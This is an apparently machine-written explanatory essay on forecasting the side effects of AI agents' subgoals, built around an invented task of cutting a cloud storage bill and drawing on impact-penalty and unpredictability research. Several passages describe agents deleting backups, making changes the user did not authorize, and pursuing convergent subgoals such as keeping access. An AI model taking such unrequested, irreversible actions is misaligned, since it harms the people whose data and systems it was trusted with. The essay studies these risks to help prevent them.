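# Predicting the side effects of an AI system's subgoals in open-ended tasks

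## Subgoals, side effects and open-ended tasks

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by choosing its own steps and using tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or change settings. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text, which produces the agent's actions as well as prose. People who give an agent a large task seldom spell out the steps, so the agent sets intermediate goals. In pursuing those goals, it can change things that nobody asked it to change.

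Predicting the side effects of an agent's subgoals before it starts requires knowing what counts as finishing the task and how the agent chooses its steps. Older research deals mostly with robots and simulated agents on small boards. Newer work deals with agents that handle email, calendars and files, where a side effect may be a message to the wrong person or a missing folder.

### The storage bill

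In an invented case, a company pays $10,000 a month for cloud storage and asks an agent to cut the bill by 30%, to $7,000 or less. The agent has access to the company's cloud account and finds four cost-cutting measures there.

| Measure | What it involves | Monthly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old snapshots | Removing saved copies of disks as they stood on earlier dates | $2,000 |
| Move rarely used data | Shifting it to a cheaper, slower class of storage | $1,500 |
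| Shut down idle machines | Ending the charges for machines that nobody is using | $1,500 |
| Turn off replication | Ending the continuous copying of data to a second location | $2,500 |

The savings from different measures add together. No single measure saves the required $3,000, but any two do, though moving data and shutting down machines together only just reach that amount. The request does not mention snapshots or replication, which are the company's two safeguards against data loss.

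### Goals and subgoals

A terminal goal is a goal that a system pursues for its own sake or, for an agent that takes orders, the task as the user gave it. An instrumental subgoal is one that the system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Subgoals are common. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a blogger who writes an insightful post to gain more subscribers. In the storage case, lowering the bill is the terminal goal and deleting the old snapshots is a subgoal, which has smaller subgoals of its own, such as finding out which snapshots are old.

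It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an agent is pursuing something as a means or as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant learns from her choices. She may like vegetables, or she may can't-stand them and eat them only for her health. Her choice looks the same in both cases, but a helpful assistant should cook more vegetables in the first and look for a healthier ice cream in the second. Someone watching an agent faces the same ambiguity, often without a written statement of its goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that goals can be vague or lack any explicit formulation, so observers have to infer them from behaviour.

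The difference matters for side effects because a mere subgoal lapses once it has served its purpose. Marklund and colleagues built a small mathematical model of what happens when it doesn't lapse. An agent moves between three states. The terminal goal gives a large reward M, the stage just before it gives a reward of −1, and after each visit to the terminal goal the agent has to spend a long time in a third state that gives no reward. The best policy is to keep cycling through the states. Suppose the reward signal that steers the agent wrongly assigns M/20 to the intermediate stage. If M is large and the wait is long enough, the agent scores best by staying at the intermediate stage forever, and its true average reward is then −1, the worst possible in the model. They designed the example to be this sensitive and left a general theorem for later, so it shows that the problem can occur but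 gives little evidence of how common it is.

In the storage case, the corresponding fault would be an agent that had come to treat deleting snapshots as a goal in itself. It would keep deleting them after the bill had dropped below $7,000. A forecaster who thought the deletions were only a means of reaching that target would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop.

The AI safety literature tends to treat instrumental goals as a problem, and much of it concerns a few alarming ones, above all self-preservation and the acquisition of resources. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) calls this work a "standard model" and argues instead that such goals are structural features to manage, not failures to eliminate. This is the better starting point for a forecaster, even one who rejects the paper's larger argument, because an agent could not cut the bill without subgoals,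 and the subgoal that leads to the loss of a company's backups will usually look ordinary.

### Process, trajectory and endpoint

The process is how the system generates and selects its steps. A trajectory is the sequence of steps and resulting states in one run. The endpoint is the state in which the task counts as finished and the system stops.

Developers who test agents use a similar vocabulary. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, defines the trajectory as the complete record of one attempt and the outcome as the final state of the environment. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. In the storage bill example, the agent's closing message could truthfully report a 35% saving and omit the snapshots, so developers need to check the account itself.

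That guide also uses "the agent" to mean the model together with its harness, the software that passes the model's output to tools and feeds the results back. For forecasting purposes, the same model in a harness that asks a human before every deletion is a different system. The guide also notes that behaviour varies from run to run. Because a single process produces many trajectories, even someone who knew the process well would have to give forecasts as probabilities.

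A run may also stop before it reaches its endpoint. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small simulated boards for testing safety properties, an episode ends when the agent enters the goal cell or has taken 100 steps. Commercial agents often have similar limits. When a limit cuts a run short, the changes the agent has already made remain. For example, if an agent deletes the snapshots first and then runs out of steps, the snapshots are gone and the bill is $8,000.

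### Two senses of "open-ended"

People call a task open-ended for two different reasons, and a task can be open-ended for either reason alone.

People often call a task open-ended when the means are open. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict the number of steps or fix the path in advance. It contrasts agents with workflows, in which prewritten code determines the order of the steps. The 30% task is open in this sense, because any two or three of the measures in the table would be enough, and the agent may find a fifth that isn't listed. The task still ends at $7,000.

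"Open-ended" can also mean that a task has no finishing point. *Task (AI goal)*, an article in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, reserves the word "task" for goals that do have one. A system can satisfy such a goal as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task in this sense, since more effort always yields a better result.

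A second version of the storage request does the same. In it, the company tells the agent only to "keep the bill as low as possible". All four measures together still leave a bill of $2,500, so the agent has a reason to look for further cuts. The request sets no level at which to stop, and the word "keep" means it has no end date either.

A finishing point also limits how much preparation is worthwhile. The essay *The advantage of not being open-ended* discusses a question from a nineteenth-century sermon, whether a woodcutter with a dull axe should sharpen it first. The answer depends on how many trees there are. Suppose sharpening takes an hour and saves ten minutes a tree. It then saves time overall only if there are at least seven trees. Similarly, an agent that has to get the bill down to $7,000 once has little use for a permanent clean-up script or wider access rights. If it has to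 keep the bill down indefinitely, both may be worth the effort, and each is a subgoal with its own side effects.

A numerical target does not always give an AI system a point at which to stop. Arbital illustrates this with an example adapted from the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose that the broomstick maximizes expected value, and assigns 1 to any outcome in which the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 to any other. It has a reason to keep adding water even though the goal looks bounded in space, time and effort, because its camera or memory may be faulty and it can never be entirely certain that the cauldron is full. If one more bucket raises the probability that it is full from 0.999 to 0.9991, adding the bucket has a higher expected value than stopping, and the same reasoning applies to each further bucket until the workshop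 floods. The broomstick would not have this incentive if it instead accepted any plan with an expected value of at least 0.95, carried it out and stopped. But this rule still permits flooding, because a plan that floods the workshop also passes the threshold.

Language-model agents are not exact maximizers of expected value, but they could show a milder version of the broomstick's behaviour. Moving data and shutting down machines brings the storage bill to exactly $7,000, and an agent that gives much weight to certainty could also turn off replication to leave a margin for an unexpected charge.

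The contrast between bounded and unbounded goals also matters for design. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a general-purpose system that follows human orders of limited scope and can ask the user questions before and during the work. It contrasts this system with one that pursues long-term goals autonomously. The 30% request is closer to a limited order than "as low as possible", which is more like a long-term goal even though it only concerns a storage bill.

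### Side effects, failed tasks and requested harm

A side effect is a change the system causes that is not part of the requested result. Side effects need not be bad. For example, shutting down idle machines also saves electricity, an unrequested change that nobody will mind.

Most of the research concerns harmful side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. Its example is a self-driving car that obeys the traffic rules and yields to pedestrians, but drives through a puddle without slowing down. The car does well on travel time, but its model of its surroundings doesn't include pedestrians getting splashed.

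Leike and colleagues turned the idea into an experiment. Their motivating case is a robot that has to carry a box across a room, where an objective that covers only the box gives the robot no reason to avoid a vase in its path. On the simulated board, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 for each step, so the visible reward favours the shortest route. That route pushes a box down into a position from which it can't be moved back, while a slightly longer route pushes the box sideways so that it can still be moved back. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 5 points for a box against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner.

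Damage is easy to define here because the experimenters wrote the hidden score. Outside the laboratory, what counts as damage depends on the baseline (the state of the world to which we compare the result) and the authorization boundary (the changes the user has permitted). How to determine either one is a separate problem.

Failing at a task is different from causing a side effect. An agent that leaves the bill at $9,000 and harms nothing has failed without any important side effect, but it could have succeeded and caused a serious one by removing both safeguards to get the bill to $5,500. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that side effects that block the task are relatively easy to identify, but those that don't interfere with it are typically hard to identify at design time.

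*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It measured separately whether each run met the goal and whether it made changes the user had not authorized. About 78% of runs met the goal without an unauthorized change, 11.4% met it with one, 3.8% failed and made an unauthorized change, and 7% failed without making one. Of the successful runs, 12.8% included an unauthorized change.

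That figure needs correcting because it includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the system should have asked a question. In those tasks, any change was scored as unauthorized and the goal was scored as met by default. On the other 156 tasks, the share drops to 4.1%. A test that checked only whether the goal was met would have passed all the runs in that 4.1%. The study counts breaches of permission whether or not they caused harm.

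Harm that a user requests also falls outside the subject. If a user orders an agent to wipe a rival's backups, the loss of the backups is the requested result, so this is misuse. Saisubramanian and colleagues likewise exclude harm from deliberate attacks on the system.

Slips are a border case because they happen while an agent pursues a subgoal but are not part of its plan. For example, an agent that means to delete old snapshots may mistype a name and delete a current one. A forecaster should count this as a side effect, and therefore needs to know the agent's error rate as well as its likely plans. Real incidents mix slips with the effects of planned actions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a desktop clean-up in which roughly fifteen years of family photos vanished, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) includes 207 reports of overwritten, deleted or leaked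 files.

### What a usable forecast looks like

"The agent may endanger the company's data" is a warning. Nobody could later show that it was wrong. A usable forecast gives the probability of a named side effect, for a named system, task, environment and period. For example, with an invented number:

> If this model, in this harness, is given the 30% task in the company's live account with administrator rights, there is an 8% probability that it will both delete the old snapshots and turn off replication within 24 hours.

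The event has to be defined precisely enough that someone with the complete logs could tell whether it occurred without asking the forecaster what he meant. For example, suppose the agent deletes the snapshots and turns replication off, then turns replication on again an hour later. The event as worded above has occurred, but it would not have if the forecast were about the state of the account at the end of the run.

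*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) expresses the same form mathematically. The simplest version estimates p(V | i, s, u), the probability of a measurable outcome V given a task instance i, system s and user u. Fuller versions add the history so far and a horizon h, which is how far ahead V is predicted. In the storage case, V is the loss of both safeguards, h is 24 hours, and the description of the instance includes the environment. The formula includes the user because the agent acts differently when a manager answers its questions within a minute.

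The paper also illustrates why an average is not enough. It describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of its trips. For one system, success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is. For another it depends on fog, and for two more, predicting the result requires knowing both. A passenger heading into the mountains on a foggy day learns little from the 62.5% figure. Similarly, an agent's rate of side effects across all its jobs is a weak guide to whether it will cause them in a job where two of the four available measures remove a backup.

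The forecaster also does not have to predict every command the agent will type, because whether the snapshots survive is a much smaller question. The paper describes predicting each step as impractical and possibly undesirable, since people use AI systems partly to get solutions they could not have produced themselves.

The forecast should be a probability even when the forecaster knows the system well. Suppose an event happens in 70% of otherwise identical runs. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The best possible forecast is 0.7, and its average score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecast of 1, equivalent to answering "yes", would average 0.30.

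To arrive at such a number, a forecaster works in this order:

1. State the endpoint and the changes that the user has permitted.
2. List the subgoals that the system is likely to adopt.
3. Learn how the system chooses among them.
4. Project what each subgoal would change.
5. Estimate how often those changes occur in comparable runs.
6. Revise the forecast while the agent works, and check it afterwards against what happened.

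## Why the endpoint alone does not settle the side effects

People can often predict where a capable system will end up better than they can predict how it will get there. But a forecaster can't predict the side effects from the endpoint alone. In the storage task, the endpoint is a bill of $7,000 or less, and two agents can reach the same bill but leave the company with very different backups.

### Predicting the win without the moves

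The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Weaker players therefore can't predict its moves, but they can be confident that it will beat them. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't extrapolate his stories past the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The more intelligent we think a program is, the less sure we are of its exact actions and the surer we are of the final outcome.

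Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves. He can be well calibrated even if he knows nothing about chess. If there are 20 legal moves and he gives each 5%, the moves he rates at 5% will happen 5% of the time. Now imagine a second player, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random according to the observer's probabilities. In any position, his forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and may well expect to beat RandomBlue.

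If the observer could follow every line of play to its end, his probabilities for the moves would also fix his probabilities for the result. He lacks the computing power for that, so he has to base his belief about the result on knowing that Deep Blue looks for moves that win. If Deep Blue makes a move that he thought unlikely, it has probably found a better move than the best he could find, and he should lower his estimate of his own chances. The same move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad move picked at random, so he should expect to win sooner. Arbital makes an exception for very simple, closed domains. In noughts and crosses, for instance, the observer may already know the best play, and no opponent can improve on it.

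Knowing that an agent is capable helps predict whether it will succeed, but it helps much less with predicting side effects, because those depend on the steps the agent takes. For example, knowing that Deep Blue is a strong player hardly helps predict whether it will still have its queen at the end of a game, since a strong player gives up its queen when that wins the game and keeps it otherwise. In chess this doesn't matter, because a win without the queen counts just as much, but a company does care if it loses its backups while an agent completes a task.

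A forecaster also learns less about harm than about success when an agent does something surprising. If a capable agent picks a cost-cutting measure that the forecaster thought unlikely, he should suspect that the measure saves more than he expected, but he has no similar reason to think that it does less damage.

### Six ways to reach $7,000

Any two of the four measures in the storage case reach the target, so six pairs would work. Only one pair, deleting the old snapshots and turning off replication, removes both safeguards. The chance that the company loses both depends on how the agent chooses among the pairs.

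| How the agent chooses | Chance of losing both safeguards if the target is $7,000 | The same chance if the bill should be as low as possible |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with all pairs equally likely | 1 in 6 | 100% |
| Largest saving first | 100% | 100% |
| Most reversible measure first | 0% | 100% |

An agent that takes the largest saving first turns off replication ($2,500) and then deletes the snapshots ($2,000). This lowers the bill to $5,500 but removes both safeguards. An agent that prefers reversible measures shuts down the idle machines and moves the rarely used data, both of which it can undo. That brings the bill to exactly $7,000, and it stops. This agent would keep at least one safeguard even if replication came earlier in its order, as it arguably should, since replication is also easy to turn on again. Deleting snapshots is irreversible and so comes last, and any two of the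 other three measures are enough.

The figure of 1 in 6 assumes that the agent picks a pair of measures at random. A forecaster who knows nothing about the agent could just as well assume that every combination sufficient to reach the target is equally likely, including sets of three or four measures. There are eleven such combinations: six pairs, four sets of three, and the set of all four. Four of the eleven remove both safeguards, so the estimate rises from 17% to 36%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about the agent.

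Giving each pair a probability of 1 in 6 is like giving a 5% probability to each of Deep Blue's 20 moves. These probabilities are calibrated when averaged over all six pairs, because exactly one pair has to happen. But they don't help predict whether the agent will choose the one pair the company is worried about, which a largest-saving-first agent would choose every time.

A forecaster who isn't sure how the agent chooses can assign a probability to each method. In an invented example, he might give a 50% chance to the agent taking the largest saving first, 30% to it taking the most reversible measure first, and 20% to it picking a pair at random. His forecast is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1/6, or about 53%. Nearly all of this comes from his belief that the agent may take the largest saving first, so he should check that belief.

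The same problem arises in programming. *ANTE* (2026), a paper about coding agents that forecast an edit's effects before making it, gives the example of an agent that has to fix one failing test out of 242 in a repository. The test covers a function that reads dates, which three other pieces of code call. The agent can make the test pass by changing the function's output, which breaks the callers, or by adding a default value, which leaves all the other tests passing. Someone who knew only that the agent would make the test pass couldn't tell whether the callers would break.

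There is reason to expect harmful combinations more often than a random draw would produce them. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on systems that optimize a function of many variables when the objective depends on only some of them. Such a system will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. In the storage case, the objective depends on the bill but not on the number of backup copies. Every copy costs money, so an optimizer has a reason to push that number towards zero. Russell claims only that this happens often, and the $7,000 target limits the effect, because deleting more copies gains nothing once the agent has reached it.

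If the company sets no target and asks for a bill "as low as possible", nothing in the request limits how far the agent cuts. An agent that takes the request literally will use all four measures in some order and remove both safeguards. Its method of choosing among them then changes the side effects only if the run ends early. After two steps, the agent that prefers large savings has removed both safeguards, while the agent that prefers reversible measures has removed neither. After all four measures, the agent keeps looking for savings that aren't on the list, and may find test databases, old logs or a colleague's archive. What it finds depends on where it looks, so here too the forecaster needs to know about the agent's process.

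### Whether the agent stops at the target

In the middle column of the table, we assume that an agent with a numerical target stops once it reaches the target. The enchanted broomstick from the previous section didn't stop, because it could always slightly increase the probability that the cauldron was full.

Suppose a full cauldron is worth 1 to the broom and anything else is worth 0. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance the cauldron is not full, and that each extra precaution halves this chance. The first precaution then adds 0.005 to the expected value, the second adds 0.0025, and the nth adds 0.01/2ⁿ. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so the broom always has a reason to take another precaution unless precautions carry some penalty.

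Now suppose each precaution carries a penalty of 0.0001. The sixth adds about 0.00016, which is more than the penalty, but the seventh would add only about 0.00008, so the broom stops after six. By then the chance that the cauldron is not full has dropped to about 0.016%.

A rough estimate of the penalty the agent assigns to each precaution is enough to forecast roughly how far it will go. With a penalty of 0.0001, the broom stops after six precautions. At ten times that penalty it stops after three, and at a tenth of it after nine. But a side effect restrains the agent only if the agent counts it in the penalty. If the 0.0001 covers the effort of carrying a bucket but not the wet floor, the broom takes all six precautions even if the workshop floods at the third. Similarly, turning off replication to leave a margin under $7,000 takes the storage agent a few seconds of work. Whether the agent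 also counts the loss of the second copy depends on the agent and can't be inferred from the target.

In Soares's discussion of the same broom, the program doesn't check every possible action, because there may not be time. It looks through some of them and picks one that scores relatively high. An agent built this way chooses only among the measures it considers, so the order in which it searches the cloud account can determine which pair it finds.

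He also warns that a system with a limited overall goal may contain subprocesses that maximize something else, such as memory efficiency. The storage agent might hand part of the work to a second agent and tell it to find every possible saving. That part of the work would then have no stopping point, even though the company asked for only 30%.

### Is prediction impossible in principle?

Some authors hold that nobody can predict what a sufficiently intelligent system will do. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof. His claim is that people can't precisely and consistently predict the specific actions such a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its terminal goals. The proof works by contradiction:

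1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. This makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, no person is. So nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

Step 3 is the weak point. Someone with a second copy of Deep Blue, running with the same settings on the same hardware, could enter the position, wait for the answer and predict the original's move. He could play as well as Deep Blue by copying its moves, even if he were a terrible chess player. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by saying that the programmer gives up the ability to predict the exact moves "without machine aid". A reader's comment under the article adds that people could, in principle, work through all of Deep Blue's computations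 on paper. This would take an unfeasible amount of time, as the commenter admits, whereas running a copy on a second computer would not.

This is quite practical for a storage agent, because the company can run the same model in the same harness on a replica of its account and see what happens to the snapshots. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) proposes a similar step for agents whose behaviour drifts as they learn on the job. When a monitor detects possible drift, a mirrored version of the agent starts up in a sandbox, a controlled environment that reproduces the real operating conditions. The paper recommends trying many scenarios to see several possible outcomes, because agents don't act the same way every time. Even an exact copy of the storage agent could keep the snapshots in one run and delete them in the next, so a forecaster can use copies to estimate how often the agent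 deletes them.

Even for a forecaster who has no copy, the proof shows only that at least one of the system's decisions will escape prediction. The forecaster may still be able to predict most of them. For example, any beginner can predict Deep Blue's move when it is in check and has only one legal move. The paper's later journal version has a more careful subtitle, which the survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists as "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent".

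A forecast of side effects needs only the probability of a class of consequences, such as all the runs in which both safeguards disappear, and not a prediction of every action. Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says unpredictability doesn't rule out better-than-random statistical prediction, and he cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes whose details can be worked out only by simulating every step. They found that some of these processes become predictable at a coarser level of description. But the coarse description has to include the side effects being forecast. "The bill falls below $7,000" is coarse and easy to predict, but it leaves out what happens to the backups.

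Yampolskiy also writes that infinitely many paths lead to every desirable state of the world, and that most of them have negative side effects. He doesn't argue for this, but the storage case fits, since five of the six pairs remove at least one safeguard. However, the number of harmful paths doesn't determine how likely an agent is to take one. An agent that begins with idle machines and rarely used data always takes the sixth pair, which removes no safeguards.

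Yampolskiy's subject is also more extreme than an agent that cuts storage bills. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, and he deliberately focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that a simple program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. Most current agents fall somewhere between these cases, and greater intelligence than ours isn't the only thing that makes them hard to predict. As the 2019 paper notes, a system can be less competent than a human overall and still surprise people, because it searches among strategies that humans handle badly.

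Alfonseca and colleagues make a related argument from computability theory that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something unsafe. We can add an unsafe action to any program so that the action happens only if the program finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether the unsafe action occurs could then also tell whether any program finishes, which mathematicians have proved impossible.

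The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. The result concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. A program that prints one harmless sentence and ends is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

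Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its work. Many current agents can already write and run their own scripts. But a script for cutting a storage bill is unlikely to be an arbitrary program, since it will mostly list, move and delete files. CSER concedes that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice, which is the difficulty a forecaster actually faces.

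In an essay on what they call the "prediction problem", Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the difficulty extends to particular systems. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain how its deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated. If a fairly simple procedure could predict with certainty whether an agent will cause harm, a sufficiently intelligent agent could apply it to itself and know the result in advance. They conclude that no such procedure exists.

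They admit that the argument doesn't apply to probabilistic predictions. For example, a person can be fairly confident that he won't have ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in any detail. They are still sceptical of probabilities for two reasons. They want provable margins of error when human survival is at stake, and they take the good regulator theorem to imply that anything able to control an AI system would have to share its structure, and might then be just as dangerous.

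Neither reason matters much in the storage case, because people accept unproven margins of error for most business decisions, and predicting whether an agent will delete snapshots is different from controlling the agent. Both reasons matter more for a system too dangerous to run even as a copy.

### Three routes to a prediction

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A forecaster therefore can't infer what an agent is trying to do from how capable it is. But Bostrom also describes three ways to predict a superintelligence's motivation, which a forecaster can adapt to ordinary agents.

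One basis for prediction is *design competence*. If the designers can build an agent that stably pursues the goal they chose, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, perhaps even before it exists. This inference fails if the designers made a mistake. Even when it works, it mostly lets us predict the endpoint. Bostrom points out that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more, so its steps can change while its final goal stays fixed. In the storage case, it is more useful to know how the design affects the agent's methods, for example whether the harness makes it ask a human before it deletes anything.

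Another route is *inheritance*. Bostrom suggests that a digital mind copied from a human brain might keep that person's motives, though he cautions that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Language models are loosely analogous because they learn from text that people wrote. A model may have picked up system administrators' good habit of testing a backup before deleting an old one, and their bad habit of assuming that somebody else has done so. The analogy suggests what to look for, but it doesn't establish that the agent has either habit.

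The third route uses *convergent instrumental reasons*. Some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for so many final goals that we can expect an agent to pursue them even if we don't know its final goal. Bostrom thinks this route becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, because they are more likely to recognize what would help them. It gives a forecaster a reason to expect the storage agent to keep its access rights until the work is done, but little help in choosing between the six pairs, since they all reach the target.

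### Why aligned goals don't replace the forecast

Someone might reply that predicting the side effects of subgoals is unnecessary if the agent has the right goals. Nobody has to predict the next move of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as long as the move brings it closer to winning. By the same reasoning, a company would only have to make sure that its agent has the same goals as the company.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this objection fallacious. They agree that safety doesn't require predicting every output, but it does require predicting whether the system's behaviour will lead to results within some target set, such as the states of the account in which at least one safeguard survives. The claim that an agent has the right goals is already a prediction of this kind, so it needs evidence like any other.

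The paper supports this by considering two views of what a system's goals, or its utility function, could be. On the first view, they just summarize what the system tends to do, so inferring safe behaviour from safe goals is circular. On the second, the system learned them in training, and someone has to find out what it learned. For example, a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth may have learned to solve labyrinths, or it may have learned to prefer red ground. If it prefers red ground, it might start painting the floor once it has access to red paint. Knowing the goals would solve the problem if engineers could write them directly into the system. But the most promising current systems acquire their behaviour through training, and according to the paper, this shows no sign of changing soon.

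The charge of circularity is only partly fair, because a summary of past behaviour can still be evidence about future behaviour. If an agent has asked before deleting backups in 200 earlier jobs, it is more likely to ask in the next one, whatever its goals consist in. How far such records carry over to a new situation is a separate and difficult question. The charge does show, however, that nobody can take the goals as given.

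AlphaGo is a misleading comparison for the same reason as Deep Blue. In a board game, winning is all that anyone wants from the program. A storage agent whose goal matched the company's wishes about the bill could still choose any of the six pairs. For the company to be safe, the agent's goals would also have to cover the backups, the archives and anything else its measures might affect.

Even knowing the agent's goals would not be enough to predict its side effects. An agent may care about preserving the company's data and still delete the old snapshots because it wrongly believes that another copy exists. The forecast therefore also depends on what the agent believes about the account.

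## Stating the endpoint and deciding what counts as a side effect

Before estimating any probability, a forecaster has to decide when the task ends and which changes count as side effects. Two people who disagree about either can reach different conclusions from the same logs.

### An endpoint that someone can check

"Cut the storage bill by 30%" leaves a lot open. It doesn't specify which month's bill, by when, or what the agent may use up on the way. A checkable endpoint has a target state, a time limit, a resource limit and a list of what must remain true. For the storage task, it might read:

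> The projected monthly charge, at today's prices, is $7,000 or less and stays there for a week. The agent has 24 hours to make changes and may spend up to $50 on its own computing. At least one of the two safeguards works throughout, and the staff can still open every file they could open before.

The target is a state that has to last for a week. If the endpoint were the act of lowering the bill, an agent could lower it, get the credit and then restart the idle machines. Checking the endpoint requires reading the charge from the account rather than relying on a tool's success message or the agent's closing message. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a study of what agents do with their permissions, found that some operations appeared to succeed but did not produce the intended change.

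The time and resource limits matter most when the company asks for a bill "as low as possible". A 24-hour limit gives that request a stopping point, but a fast agent could still apply all four measures in the first ten minutes. Only the last sentence of the endpoint protects the backups, and the word "throughout" extends that protection to the whole run.

Nobody can list everything that should stay as it is. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) relates this difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify everything an action leaves unchanged. Researchers have therefore looked for general definitions of a side effect.

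### Forbidden changes and distances

A list of forbidden changes is the simplest definition, and it works well when people know exactly what the agent must avoid. For open-ended tasks, Leike and colleagues call such lists labour-intensive and brittle. Arbital's *Low impact* adds that a list of dangerous changes becomes less reliable if the agent gains the ability to affect new things. For example, a ban on deleting snapshots doesn't cover shortening how long the company keeps them.

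A strict ban can also block the task. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room with a robot that breaks eggs for an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but only the eggs are necessary. Instead of banning irreversible changes, they subtract a penalty from the reward:

total reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is the baseline, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets how heavily that deviation is penalized. With a suitable β, it is worth breaking eggs to make an omelette but not worth breaking the vase to save a few seconds.

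One simple choice for d adds up the differences in many variables, such as the number of files, their names and their locations:

d(s; s′) = Σ wₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ|

where xₖ is the value of variable k and wₖ is its weight. This needs no theory of why a change matters, which is convenient, but the result depends heavily on the variables and weights. With equal weights, renaming 10,000 files would come out far worse than deleting the only backup.

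### Choosing the baseline

Suppose the company has a rule that deletes snapshots after a year, and one expires during the agent's run. If the baseline is the *starting state*, the loss counts against the agent, giving it a reason to suspend the rule. Krakovna and colleagues tested this on a small board with a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touched the sushi. Under two of the three penalties they tried, an agent with the starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

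The *inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. The snapshot expires in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But on another board, where the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke, this baseline gave the agent a reason to undo its work. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several penalties, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its points and put it back.

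The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each change then counts once, and the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. Once the agent has put a vase on the belt, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing more, so the breakage isn't counted. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses this by comparing a simulation of several steps of inaction after the action with a simulation of the same number of steps without the action.

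Even that isn't always enough. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The simulation penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so the agent has no incentive to close it. The 2020 paper therefore goes back to measuring inaction from the start of the run, whereas the 2018 paper favoured the stepwise version. The storage agent would face the same problem if it had to lift a deletion lock before moving data.

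A forecaster can usually follow the 2020 paper and compare the account with what it would have been if the agent had never run. The vase on the belt is less of a worry here because the forecaster is only counting changes, so the agent has no penalty to manipulate.

### Reachable states, other goals and future tasks

Some measures look at what remains possible after the change instead of counting differences. Let R(x; y) stand for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It equals γᴺ if the best route takes N steps, where γ is a number at or just below 1, and 0 if there is no route. The *unreachability* of the baseline is then

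d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

With γ = 1, this penalizes only irreversible changes, so it needs no list of variables. But it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. Breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* replaces this with the average loss of access to all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

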